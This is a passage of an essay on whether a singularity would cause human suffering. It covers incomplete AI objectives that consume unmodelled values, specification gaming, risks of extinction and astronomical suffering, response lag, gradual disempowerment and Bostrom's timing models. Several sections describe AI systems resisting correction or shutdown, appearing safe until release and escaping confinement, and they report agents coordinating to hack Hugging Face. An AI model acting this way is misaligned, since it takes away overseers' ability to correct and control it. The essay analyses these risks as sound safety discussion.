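Welfare rises until the idle land runs out, because nobody has to give up any food. After that, the AI can get more factory land only by taking farmland. At (9, 1), adding factory land raises welfare at a rate of 1/9, while losing farmland lowers it at a rate of 1. By (9.9, 0.1), the AI's score has risen another 10%, but people have lost everything they had gained. Welfare then falls without limit as the food runs out. An equal split of the land would have given people a welfare of 3.22.

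An observer who watched only the first stage would have concluded that the AI was good for people, and a weaker AI that never got beyond nine units would have had an excellent record. The same objective becomes harmful when the AI is powerful enough to use up the slack. A singularity could cause unforeseen harm in this way even if the designers had tested their system honestly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the AI could reduce it further to gain more of something in its objective. They point out that this may not be a disaster, since the lowest level may be tolerable. If a law in the example reserved half a unit of land for farming, the AI would stop at (9.5, 0.5), and people would still be better off than at the start.

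Their main theorem gives the conditions under which loss is certain. It concerns the set of possible states of the world that are at least as good as a chosen level of welfare. The set must be compact for every level, however low, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, pursuing any incomplete objective for long enough brings welfare down to the chosen level or below. If the set is not compact for every level, this guarantee fails.

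Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. If welfare in the example were simply a + b, swapping farmland for factory land would cost people nothing, and the theorem would not apply. (The version with logarithms departs a little from the paper's set-up, since food can't fall below zero, but the mechanism is the same.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but the objective they give it counts only the first two. Total value rises, levels off and then drops. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

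The theorem supports the narrow-target argument without relying on intuitions about alien minds. But it applies only to a robot that pursues one fixed objective to the limit while nobody protects what the objective leaves out, and real AI systems may not behave like that. A very low W could also describe either a world of starving people or a world in which everyone has died.

### Death or suffering

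The leading advocates of the narrow-target argument mostly predict death. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. In *Losing the Future*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that machines would then harvest the energy of the stars for some purpose such as making tiny titanium cubes, and that there might be nobody left to be happy or unhappy about it. Their best guess is that an efficient superintelligence would not need consciousness, though they aren't certain.

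If this view is right and people die out, there would be little or no human suffering in the long run, though there could be a great deal along the way. An AI that slowly took over the farmland, for example, would cause years of hunger and fear before people died out. The narrow-target argument gives no reason to expect extinction to be slow rather than quick.

People often conflate death and suffering. The essay *Varieties of Doom* criticizes the word "doom" for covering some outcomes less bad than death and others worse, which makes people who use it seem to agree more than they do. Arguments for expecting extinction are not, by themselves, reasons to expect lasting misery.

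Vinge raised the possibility of something worse than extinction but didn't explain how it might happen to ordinary people. Sotala and Gloor (2017) explain more in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, which is about severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Much of their paper is about artificial and simulated minds, but one of their routes could also affect living humans. In this route, which they call flawed realization, a superintelligence gets human values mostly right but makes one serious mistake.

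An AI that shares most human values could be worse for people than one with completely alien aims. The alien one would have little reason to keep people alive, while the other probably would keep them alive, and they would have to live with whatever it got wrong. Sotala and Gloor recall that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they thought preventing the "improper" dreams the drugs might cause mattered more than preventing the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values of that sort could impose them on everyone. It might also learn the widespread wish to see criminals suffer, at a time when medicine could keep prisoners alive indefinitely.

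This complicates the case for alignment research. Moving an AI's aims from alien to almost right could make extinction less likely but suffering more likely, and the risk of suffering would fall again only as the remaining errors disappeared. I find this plausible but would not rely on it much as a forecast. An AI that had learned most of what people care about would have to miss or override their dislike of pain, which is among the most common human values and very hard to overlook. Sotala and Gloor note that nobody wants things to go badly for its own sake, which makes a world designed to be good more likely than one designed to be bad. They describe routes to disaster that they call reasonably probable, but they don't estimate the probabilities.

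They also think that a superintelligence with good aims, if it became the world's highest decision-maker, could prevent almost any kind of mass suffering, including kinds that people would otherwise inflict on each other. Progress without such guidance has an uneven record. They cite a 2017 estimate that 795 million people were hungry while a third of all food was wasted, even though the world could produce enough for everyone.

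Sotala and Gloor think it should be much easier to give an AI aims that avoid the worst outcomes than aims that achieve the best ones. They suggest a simple fallback goal that would take over if the main one failed certain safety checks. Designers would need to choose this goal carefully, because if it were "reduce suffering", a rival AI could get its way by threatening to torture people.

### Whether good behavior now is evidence

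The narrow-target argument predates AI systems that could hold a conversation. Today's models can discuss human values in detail, and many users think they seem well aligned. An optimist can therefore argue that training on human writing has already solved much of a problem that Yudkowsky expected to be extremely hard.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice. It might act that way now for many reasons, some of which would stop applying if it became powerful enough to reshape the world. An AI may also understand what people value without caring about it, just as a con artist may understand his victim very well.

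Experiments with simpler systems show how the difference can arise. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers mistakenly rewarded it for points rather than for winning, so it steered in circles forever to collect points and never won the race. In another experiment, researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, but it kept collecting them where there were no monsters. The rewards in this experiment were reasonable, and the mistake appeared only when the surroundings changed.

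These cases show that training can produce the wrong aim without anyone noticing at first. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in large modern models, which learn from a huge range of human writing before any reward training. Scott Alexander's summary of the worry, in his Astral Codex Ten review of the 2025 book, is that developers don't yet know how to give an AI specific goals, so they have been adding "superficial tendencies towards compliance" and trusting that the systems are too dumb for mistakes to matter much.

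As Lawfare noted in its review, Yudkowsky and Soares are not worried about any AI that exists now. Most good news about current models therefore does little to weaken their argument. By the same standard, incidents in which deployed models ignored instructions can't add much support. Good behavior should still be some evidence against their argument, especially in situations unlike those in training or where a model has no sign that anyone is watching. It would be stronger evidence if researchers could look inside a model and tell whether it was pursuing the aim its makers intended.

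### How exact the aims must be

Another objection is that an AI doesn't need perfect values, because people get along well enough with institutions whose aims differ from theirs. The land example gives this some support. Suppose the AI's objective is ln a + 0.1 × ln b, which gives food only a tenth of the weight that people give it. The AI would then allocate about 9.09 units of land to factories and 0.91 to farms, and welfare would be 2.11. People would do worse than under an equal split, but far better than at the start. In this model, disaster comes from leaving food out of the objective altogether, and even a small weight on food prevents it.

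Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this and reject the comparison. They write that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI that places a low weight on food will protect people from hunger, but it won't protect their freedom or friendships if its objective leaves those out.

Small errors can also do more damage than in the land example. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pass through a useful intermediate state on the way to its goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward but commits the agent to a very long spell in a third state. If the objective mistakenly gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent does better to stay there for good, and it never reaches the goal its designers wanted. For example, if reaching the goal earns 100 and is followed by 1,000 steps that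 earn nothing, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 a step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. Whether an almost correct objective is good enough therefore depends on the kind of error as well as its size.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that engineers would not have to list every human value and get each weight right. In principle, engineers could build an AI that aimed to do what people mean and worked out the details for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can do this while companies are racing each other and using present methods, which grow an AI through training instead of designing its aims directly. Their disagreement with the optimists is therefore largely about engineering. If training can reliably make an AI aim to do what people mean, the many requirements of human wellbeing are much less of an obstacle.

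Some critics think the case depends on too many assumptions all being true, an objection Alexander calls reasonable. Suppose someone gives each of four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened: superintelligence arrives, it has aims of its own, those aims are wrong, and nobody can stop it. The chance of all four is then 41%, which is low enough to reject the book's title as a prediction but still frighteningly high. For mass suffering, the AI would also have to harm people without killing them quickly. Bales and colleagues report little consensus on the odds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, while others doubt that the risk is high enough to deserve serious attention.

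### Whether people could correct the mistake

Engineers who saw food running short could change the AI's objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work. They also show that people benefit from any progress on the objective if the AI leaves everything outside it unchanged. In the land example, the AI would then stop at (9, 1), where welfare peaks at 2.20. This second remedy is hard to apply because the list of things to leave alone is long and nobody knows all of it.

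With the first remedy, the person checks the world at regular intervals and tells the robot to work on whatever matters most then. At (9, 1) she would tell it to produce food, and the land would move back towards an equal split. This guarantees improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough between checks and doesn't prevent her from changing its objective. If the robot does waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

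A superintelligence might not allow the correction. Staying switched on and keeping the same aim are useful for achieving most aims, so an AI may resist changes or, as Bales and colleagues note, appear safe until its makers have released it. Vinge thought that confinement would fail too. He argued that a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would surely find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time. He also argued that strict rules would make a system safer but less able, and that competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

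The psychologist Steven Pinker is more hopeful. He thinks the people who design these systems can choose not to build or release dangerous ones. Companies also have a reason to be careful, since a catastrophe would be bad for business. But this helps only if they can see the danger in advance, and the AI in the land example looks like a success until it starts taking farmland.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose limiting how hard an AI optimises, to keep it within the range where its objective and human welfare still rise together. An intelligence explosion would make this harder by increasing the AI's power while leaving people's reaction time about the same. If the AI in the example converted one unit of land a year, officials would have most of a year to react after the first loss of farmland before all the gains were gone. At one unit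 a week, they would have about six days.

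## The view that speed alone would hurt people

Some writers think a singularity could hurt people even if every AI did what its makers intended. New technology would arrive faster than people could adapt to it, and some would suffer before anyone found a remedy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the fullest case for this view. They reject the common view that AI will take over if it is misaligned and solve all our remaining problems if it is aligned. They expect technology in general, as well as AI software, to advance faster once AI can do the work of human researchers. Research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, but the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once the AI total rivals the human one, the combined total will grow much faster than it does now. They conclude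 that a century of technological progress would probably take less than ten years.

### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. In this scenario, a pilot makes the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. Political events speed up too, so the Second World War lasts about seven months and 30 former colonies become independent states within a year.

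If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. On a Soviet submarine, the officer Vasili Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

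The missile crisis is the most worrying part of the thought experiment, because its peaceful end depended on people having time to reconsider. An early moon landing would have hurt nobody, but people have to adapt even to harmless inventions. A woman who was 20 in 1925 adapted to the real century's changes gradually, and many of the later ones fell to her grandchildren, who grew up with computers. In the compressed century, she would have had to adapt to all of them before she was 30.

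### When people don't speed up

If everything happened ten times as fast, including human thought, the compressed century would turn out exactly like the real one. Kennedy could fit more than three hours' thinking into his 20 minutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think the danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. They compare it to a century in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

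Institutions also keep to fixed schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out. One possible reason is a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

AI could speed up decisions too. An AI adviser could have set out Kennedy's options in seconds, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that superintelligent advisers might help a great deal. But an official would still have to read the advice and decide whether to trust it. As AI gets better at arguing for false conclusions, some officials may become so wary that they ignore good advice. New treaties can take years to negotiate, and a leader elected in quieter times may have years left in office. Some dangers could arrive before the advisers were good enough to help. A group might use moderately capable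 AI to seize a government, and would then control any better AI that came later.

Another reply is that slow or expensive physical experiments would hold back progress in many fields. Chan and colleagues add that new technologies may need specialised materials and regulatory approval, so even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much. This is a good reason to doubt a tenfold pace in every field. But drug development is one of the slow fields that MacAskill and Moorhouse name, so the same delays could hold back the treatment for a new harm.

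### What nobody has imagined

MacAskill and Moorhouse list dangers ranging from new bioweapons to a scramble for other star systems, but they think nobody might have imagined most of the technology to come. New ideas are even harder to predict than new devices, and they can change how people understand the dangers already listed. Someone in 1925 who tried hard to prepare for the next hundred years would still have missed many of the main problems. They would have missed them because of what Merton called ignorance, so more care would not have helped much.

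They argue that people who have less time to decide are more likely to make serious mistakes. That is a good reason to expect some unforeseen suffering, but it doesn't show that the suffering would outweigh the gains. They don't claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress, and they say explicitly that they are not predicting a disaster. The last century was full of chaos and tragedy, but it left the world richer, freer and more knowledgeable, with fewer people in poverty.

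### Threats that spread by themselves

Chan and colleagues describe three dangers of an intelligence explosion. Society could run out of time to steer AI and adapt to it, people could lose control of AI systems, and one country, company or branch of government could become too strong for the others to restrain.

People could lose control because they would do less and less of the research themselves. They would have fewer chances to notice faults and might forget how to fix them, while a misaligned system could pass its faults on to its successors. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests separately coordinated and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

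Checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. If a country seemed about to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, its rivals might attack first. Chan and colleagues note that this danger would be smaller if the new abilities spread quickly to other countries and companies, or if they helped defenders more than attackers.

Lack of time could hurt people even if every AI were obedient and nobody tried to seize power. The harm would depend on whether remedies could keep up with threats. In computer security they often could, because AI can find flaws for defenders as well as attackers, though a slow organisation may still take weeks to install a fix. Keeping up would be harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into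 each person.

Suppose a vaccine takes 60 days to design and another 120 to make and deliver. A new disease starts with one case, and the number of cases doubles every ten days. By day 180 there are about 262,000 cases. If AI cuts the design work to one day, the vaccine arrives on day 121, when there are about 4,400 cases. Faster design can then save only one more day, so any larger improvement has to come from factories and clinics. If AI also helped someone make a disease whose cases doubled every five days, there would be about 19 million cases by day 121.

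The order in which AI gains its abilities also matters. A model that could help design a virus might arrive before its makers had good safeguards against misuse. But AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it did at everything else, which would give people more time to prepare.

### A remedy that takes 13 years

Response lag is the time between the first harm from a technology and an effective remedy. Suppose that a company sells a food additive that slowly damages people's kidneys. Doctors take five years to notice the pattern, researchers take four to prove the cause, and officials take another four to get the additive off the shelves. The lag is 13 years, and at today's pace 13 years' worth of other new technology arrives in the meantime. At ten times today's pace, the amount is

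10 × 13 = 130 years' worth

To keep it down to 13 years' worth, doctors, researchers and officials would have to finish in about 16 months.

The figure of 130 assumes the fast pace lasts all 13 years. A singularity might be much shorter, with technology then returning to its present pace.

| How long the tenfold pace lasts | Change before the remedy, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 22 |
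| 3 years | 40 |
| 10 years | 103 |
| 13 years | 130 |

If a century's worth of change took ten years, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, all of it would be over before the additive was off the shelves.

AI could shorten the lag. If it found the pattern in medical records in six months instead of five years, the lag would fall to 8.5 years and the amount of change to 85 years' worth. If it also helped researchers prove the cause in one year, the amount of change would fall to 55 years' worth. But 40 of those 55 come from the last step, which depends on officials, courts and shopkeepers.

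These figures measure how much changes before the remedy arrives, not how much harm people suffer. Most new products do no serious damage, and 130 years' worth of progress would probably include better treatments for kidney disease. The greater problem is the number of harms needing attention at once. If one new harm appears each year and each takes 13 years to remedy, officials have about 13 to deal with at any time. At ten new harms a year, they would eventually have about 130. A government that could handle 13 might do badly with 130, even if none was worse than the additive.

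### Why output could grow while people suffered

An overloaded government might fail businesses as easily as people, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think that people would do worse. They argue that states and markets serve people partly because they depend on them to work, pay taxes, fight and obey the law. If AI could do the work and the fighting, and taxes on AI companies could fund the state, governments would have less reason to look after everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence "gradual disempowerment", and it could happen without any AI planning it. A firm might replace its staff with AI just to cut costs, or because it might otherwise lose customers to a cheaper competitor.

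David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, put the point more simply in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

Output could rise while wages fell. If an economy doubled in size while the share of income going to wages fell from 60% to 15%, total wages would fall by half, leaving people who live on them much poorer. Companies could still find customers by selling chips, energy and machines to one another.

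*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. A government that relies on oil money doesn't need its people to be productive, so it gains little by educating them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in the same position. The usual objection is that parents would still want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that this may well be true, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for schools.

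They also think AI could be worse than oil, because it wouldn't run out and could replace soldiers and civil servants. Military technology has changed the balance of power before. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers who fought with it dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth then spread more widely. AI could shift power back to a few people.

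Not all oil states have treated their people badly. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. One autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers who fear a revolt spend more on welfare. The comparison therefore supports the view that governments look after people they need or fear, but it also shows that resource income alone doesn't determine how people live.

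Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a singularity, and it could take decades. A singularity would make it harder to stop, because people could lose their bargaining power before they realised they needed to use it.

### Whether voters and owners would keep control

People can vote whether or not they have a job, and democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. Voters might therefore insist on a share of the wealth that AI produced. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

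Pensioners have working children, and most workers expect to retire, so the people who pay for pensions have their own reasons to support them. A whole population without work would have no such allies, which makes the example of pensioners less reassuring. In autocracies, people could still threaten to revolt, as in Oman, but Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to make that threat much weaker.

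Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the kinds of feedback that make matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people would notice what was happening to them, argue about it and organise. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion. That is a reason to think resistance might fail, but it doesn't show that it must, and the outcome would probably differ between countries.

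Resistance could also hurt people. Jedlička thinks major social conflict is possible, and that people might start it merely because they expect a singularity. People could therefore suffer even if the singularity never came. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

Owning property is another possible protection. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, discusses a world in about 2100 where AIs do basically all the work and people live on income from land and companies. By then, AIs have spent a few decades working with people under human property law. Many retired people already live on investments. But a person with no land or shares would depend on help from others. If the change happened ten times as fast, three decades of getting used to shared laws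 would also shrink to three years.

### How to tell whether responses are falling behind

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their software improves. These figures would show the pace of AI progress. To tell whether society was keeping up, researchers would also need to know how long remedies take.

The most direct measure is the response lag. For each new harm, a government could record when someone first reported it, when officials accepted it was real and when a remedy reached most of the victims. If technology advanced ten times as fast and the typical lag fell only by half, responses would be falling behind. A growing backlog of accepted but unremedied harms would give an earlier warning, because researchers could count them before remedies arrived. But better reporting could also make the backlog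 grow, so researchers would need to use the same counting method every year. For computer security, they could compare the time defenders take to fix a flaw with the time attackers take to exploit it.

To detect gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking three other indicators, which are the share of income that goes to workers, AI's share of the economy and the complexity of laws. If laws became too complicated for anyone to understand without AI, voters would find it hard to judge what their government was doing.

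Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If governments began to rely on AI companies for revenue the way these states rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. But Norwegians live very well, so this measure shows how little a government depends on its people's work, not how it treats them. Researchers would also need to measure people's lives directly, for example through child and infant mortality, which differed hugely between Oman and Equatorial Guinea despite their similar resource incomes.

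## The view that the gains would outweigh the harms

Two groups dispute the claim that a singularity would bring great suffering. One expects a singularity, or something close to it, and thinks it would relieve far more suffering than it caused. The other doubts that a singularity will happen and expects AI to spread slowly enough for people to correct its harms.

### Kurzweil and Deutsch

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known optimistic case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045, based on the growth of computing power. He expected medicine to improve at a similar pace once biologists could treat the body as an information system, with tiny robots in the blood repairing ageing tissue. Kurzweil described dangers,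 including engineered viruses, but thought it would be wrong to give up technology that could end so much disease and poverty.

Faster computers don't guarantee faster cures. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) cites a study of new drug approvals in the United States. Approvals per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, while computers improved enormously.

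The physicist David Deutsch argued more abstractly in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can bring about any change the laws of physics don't forbid, once they know how. Curing a disease is such a change, so diseases persist only because nobody yet knows enough. Deutsch concluded that problems are soluble, although each solution brings new problems. He also thinks a human mind can in principle understand any explanation, so he rejected the idea that a superintelligence would surpass people as people surpass dogs.

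If Deutsch is right, anything that speeds up the growth of knowledge could relieve a great deal of suffering. But his argument doesn't show how long a solution will take, and an antibiotic that arrives in 1946 can't help a man who died of an infection in 1926. Deutsch also holds that nobody can predict what people will discover, so he isn't predicting that a singularity would go well.

### A century of medicine in ten years

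Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made more specific forecasts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't expect a "Singularity", by which he means AI transforming the world within days, because growing cells and running clinical trials take time. But he thinks AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, roughly the pace of MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century.

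Amodei estimates that major discoveries, often new tools or techniques, come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that a lack of ingenuity often holds back discovery, and that AI could pursue many such discoveries at once. He also thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. The COVID mRNA vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

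His forecasts are for the five to ten years after such AI arrives.

| Subject | Forecast | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Worldwide eradication depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | At least 95% fewer cases and deaths | Some rare cancers may persist |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
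| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions | Those rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |
| Lifespan | About 150 years | Going further may be biologically impossible |
| Health in the poorest countries | About half of AI's health benefits arrive | Requires a huge effort |
| Growth in developing countries | 20% a year | A "dream scenario", not the default |

Some of these forecasts go beyond the trends behind them. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in a century, so meeting his forecast would take more than speeding up the trend. He also writes that 20% growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Even without population growth, income per person would rise from his starting figure of $2,000 to only about $5,000 after five years. It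 would take ten years to reach about $12,400, which is close to China's level.

Even if AI fell well short of these forecasts, it would relieve suffering on a scale medicine has rarely matched. But the essay describes what could happen "if everything goes right", and doesn't subtract the harm AI might do. Amodei is less confident about ending poverty than about inventing cures, and he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy. He also warns that automation could make it harder for poor countries to industrialise. A garment worker who lost her job in the first year and got a new cancer drug in the tenth might spend most of the decade unable to feed her children, even if her country became much better off over that time.

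### Counting the deaths during a delay

If AI could cure disease, slowing its development would also lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk people should accept to save those who would otherwise die waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do.

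His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. Launching superintelligence either kills everyone immediately, with probability x, or keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

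People can also choose when to launch. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the present rate. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the remaining risk, P, has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and s is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk is already below P, they should launch at once. The table starts from a 50% risk.

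| Yearly reduction in risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately | 50% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1.0% |

In the model, the best wait is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. Very slow research gives people little reason to wait, and very fast research soon completes most of the safety work. Even at a moderate pace, the best choice in the model can be to launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

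Bostrom argues that people who dislike gambling with their lives should wait longer, while people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. But he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to military laboratories. He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

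Bostrom's calculations include only people alive now, so they leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent. They also assume that everyone would share in the longer, healthier lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent. He is 58, so under the model he has more to gain from haste than a younger man. As Bostrom acknowledges, people may also care about their grandchildren or think the risk is higher than others do.

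A more serious gap in the model, where suffering is concerned, is that catastrophe always means immediate death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and he treats this as a reason to tolerate a higher chance of misalignment. That makes sense only if the survivors' lives would be worth living. Suppose failure instead meant 1,400 years of misery for everyone, with each year as bad as an ordinary year is good. Launching would then be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below 49%. If each year were ten times as bad, the limit would be about 9%. This kind of failure may be very unlikely, but longer lives would make it much worse, even though they are also what makes success so attractive.

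### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

Amodei turned from AI's benefits to its dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted companies to slow down, though he still thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also felt the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

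He had changed his mind about speed for two reasons. AI progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI agents had hacked into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning is close to Bostrom's argument that safety researchers learn most once they can study the real system.

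In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed laws including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 7 million people die in six weeks. The delay would cause that many deaths only if it held back every cure by six weeks and the cures would have prevented every death. A delay at one company would have a far smaller effect.

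Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, and he thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. In Bostrom's model, this is largely a disagreement about s. If safety research halves the risk every year, a short delay greatly reduces it. If safety research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, reducing a 50% risk to 5% takes about 22 years.

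### Doubts about the growth

All of this assumes that AI will become extremely powerful fairly soon. Thorstad doubts that AI can improve itself as fast as a singularity requires. He disputes the claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence many times over. He thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a famous 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

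Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies spent far more on it. He thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself. They would also meet bottlenecks. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

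These are good reasons to doubt growth without limit, but they don't rule out a shorter burst. Amodei's forecast for biology requires only a tenfold speedup, which would fit a century's work into ten years. Diminishing returns might not stop the burst either. Chan and colleagues' estimates account for them and still suggest that the loop could speed up, unless a shortage of computing power prevents it.

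METR found that AI had helped to double the pace of development at Anthropic, which makes the loop harder to dismiss. But a single doubling is much less than the growth that Thorstad argues against. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic accepts that AI can't yet design its successors without people and may never do so.

Even if Thorstad is right, he has shown that a singularity is unlikely, not that it would be harmless.

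### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could transform society, but they expect this to happen gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building useful products and from diffusion, in which people learn to use the products and change how they work. An AI model that reads scans well doesn't help a patient until a company has built it into a product and a hospital has tested the product, bought it and trained its staff.

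Adoption can lag even when people already have access to the product. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan on usage figures from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On a given day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users had been using the company's more capable reasoning models.

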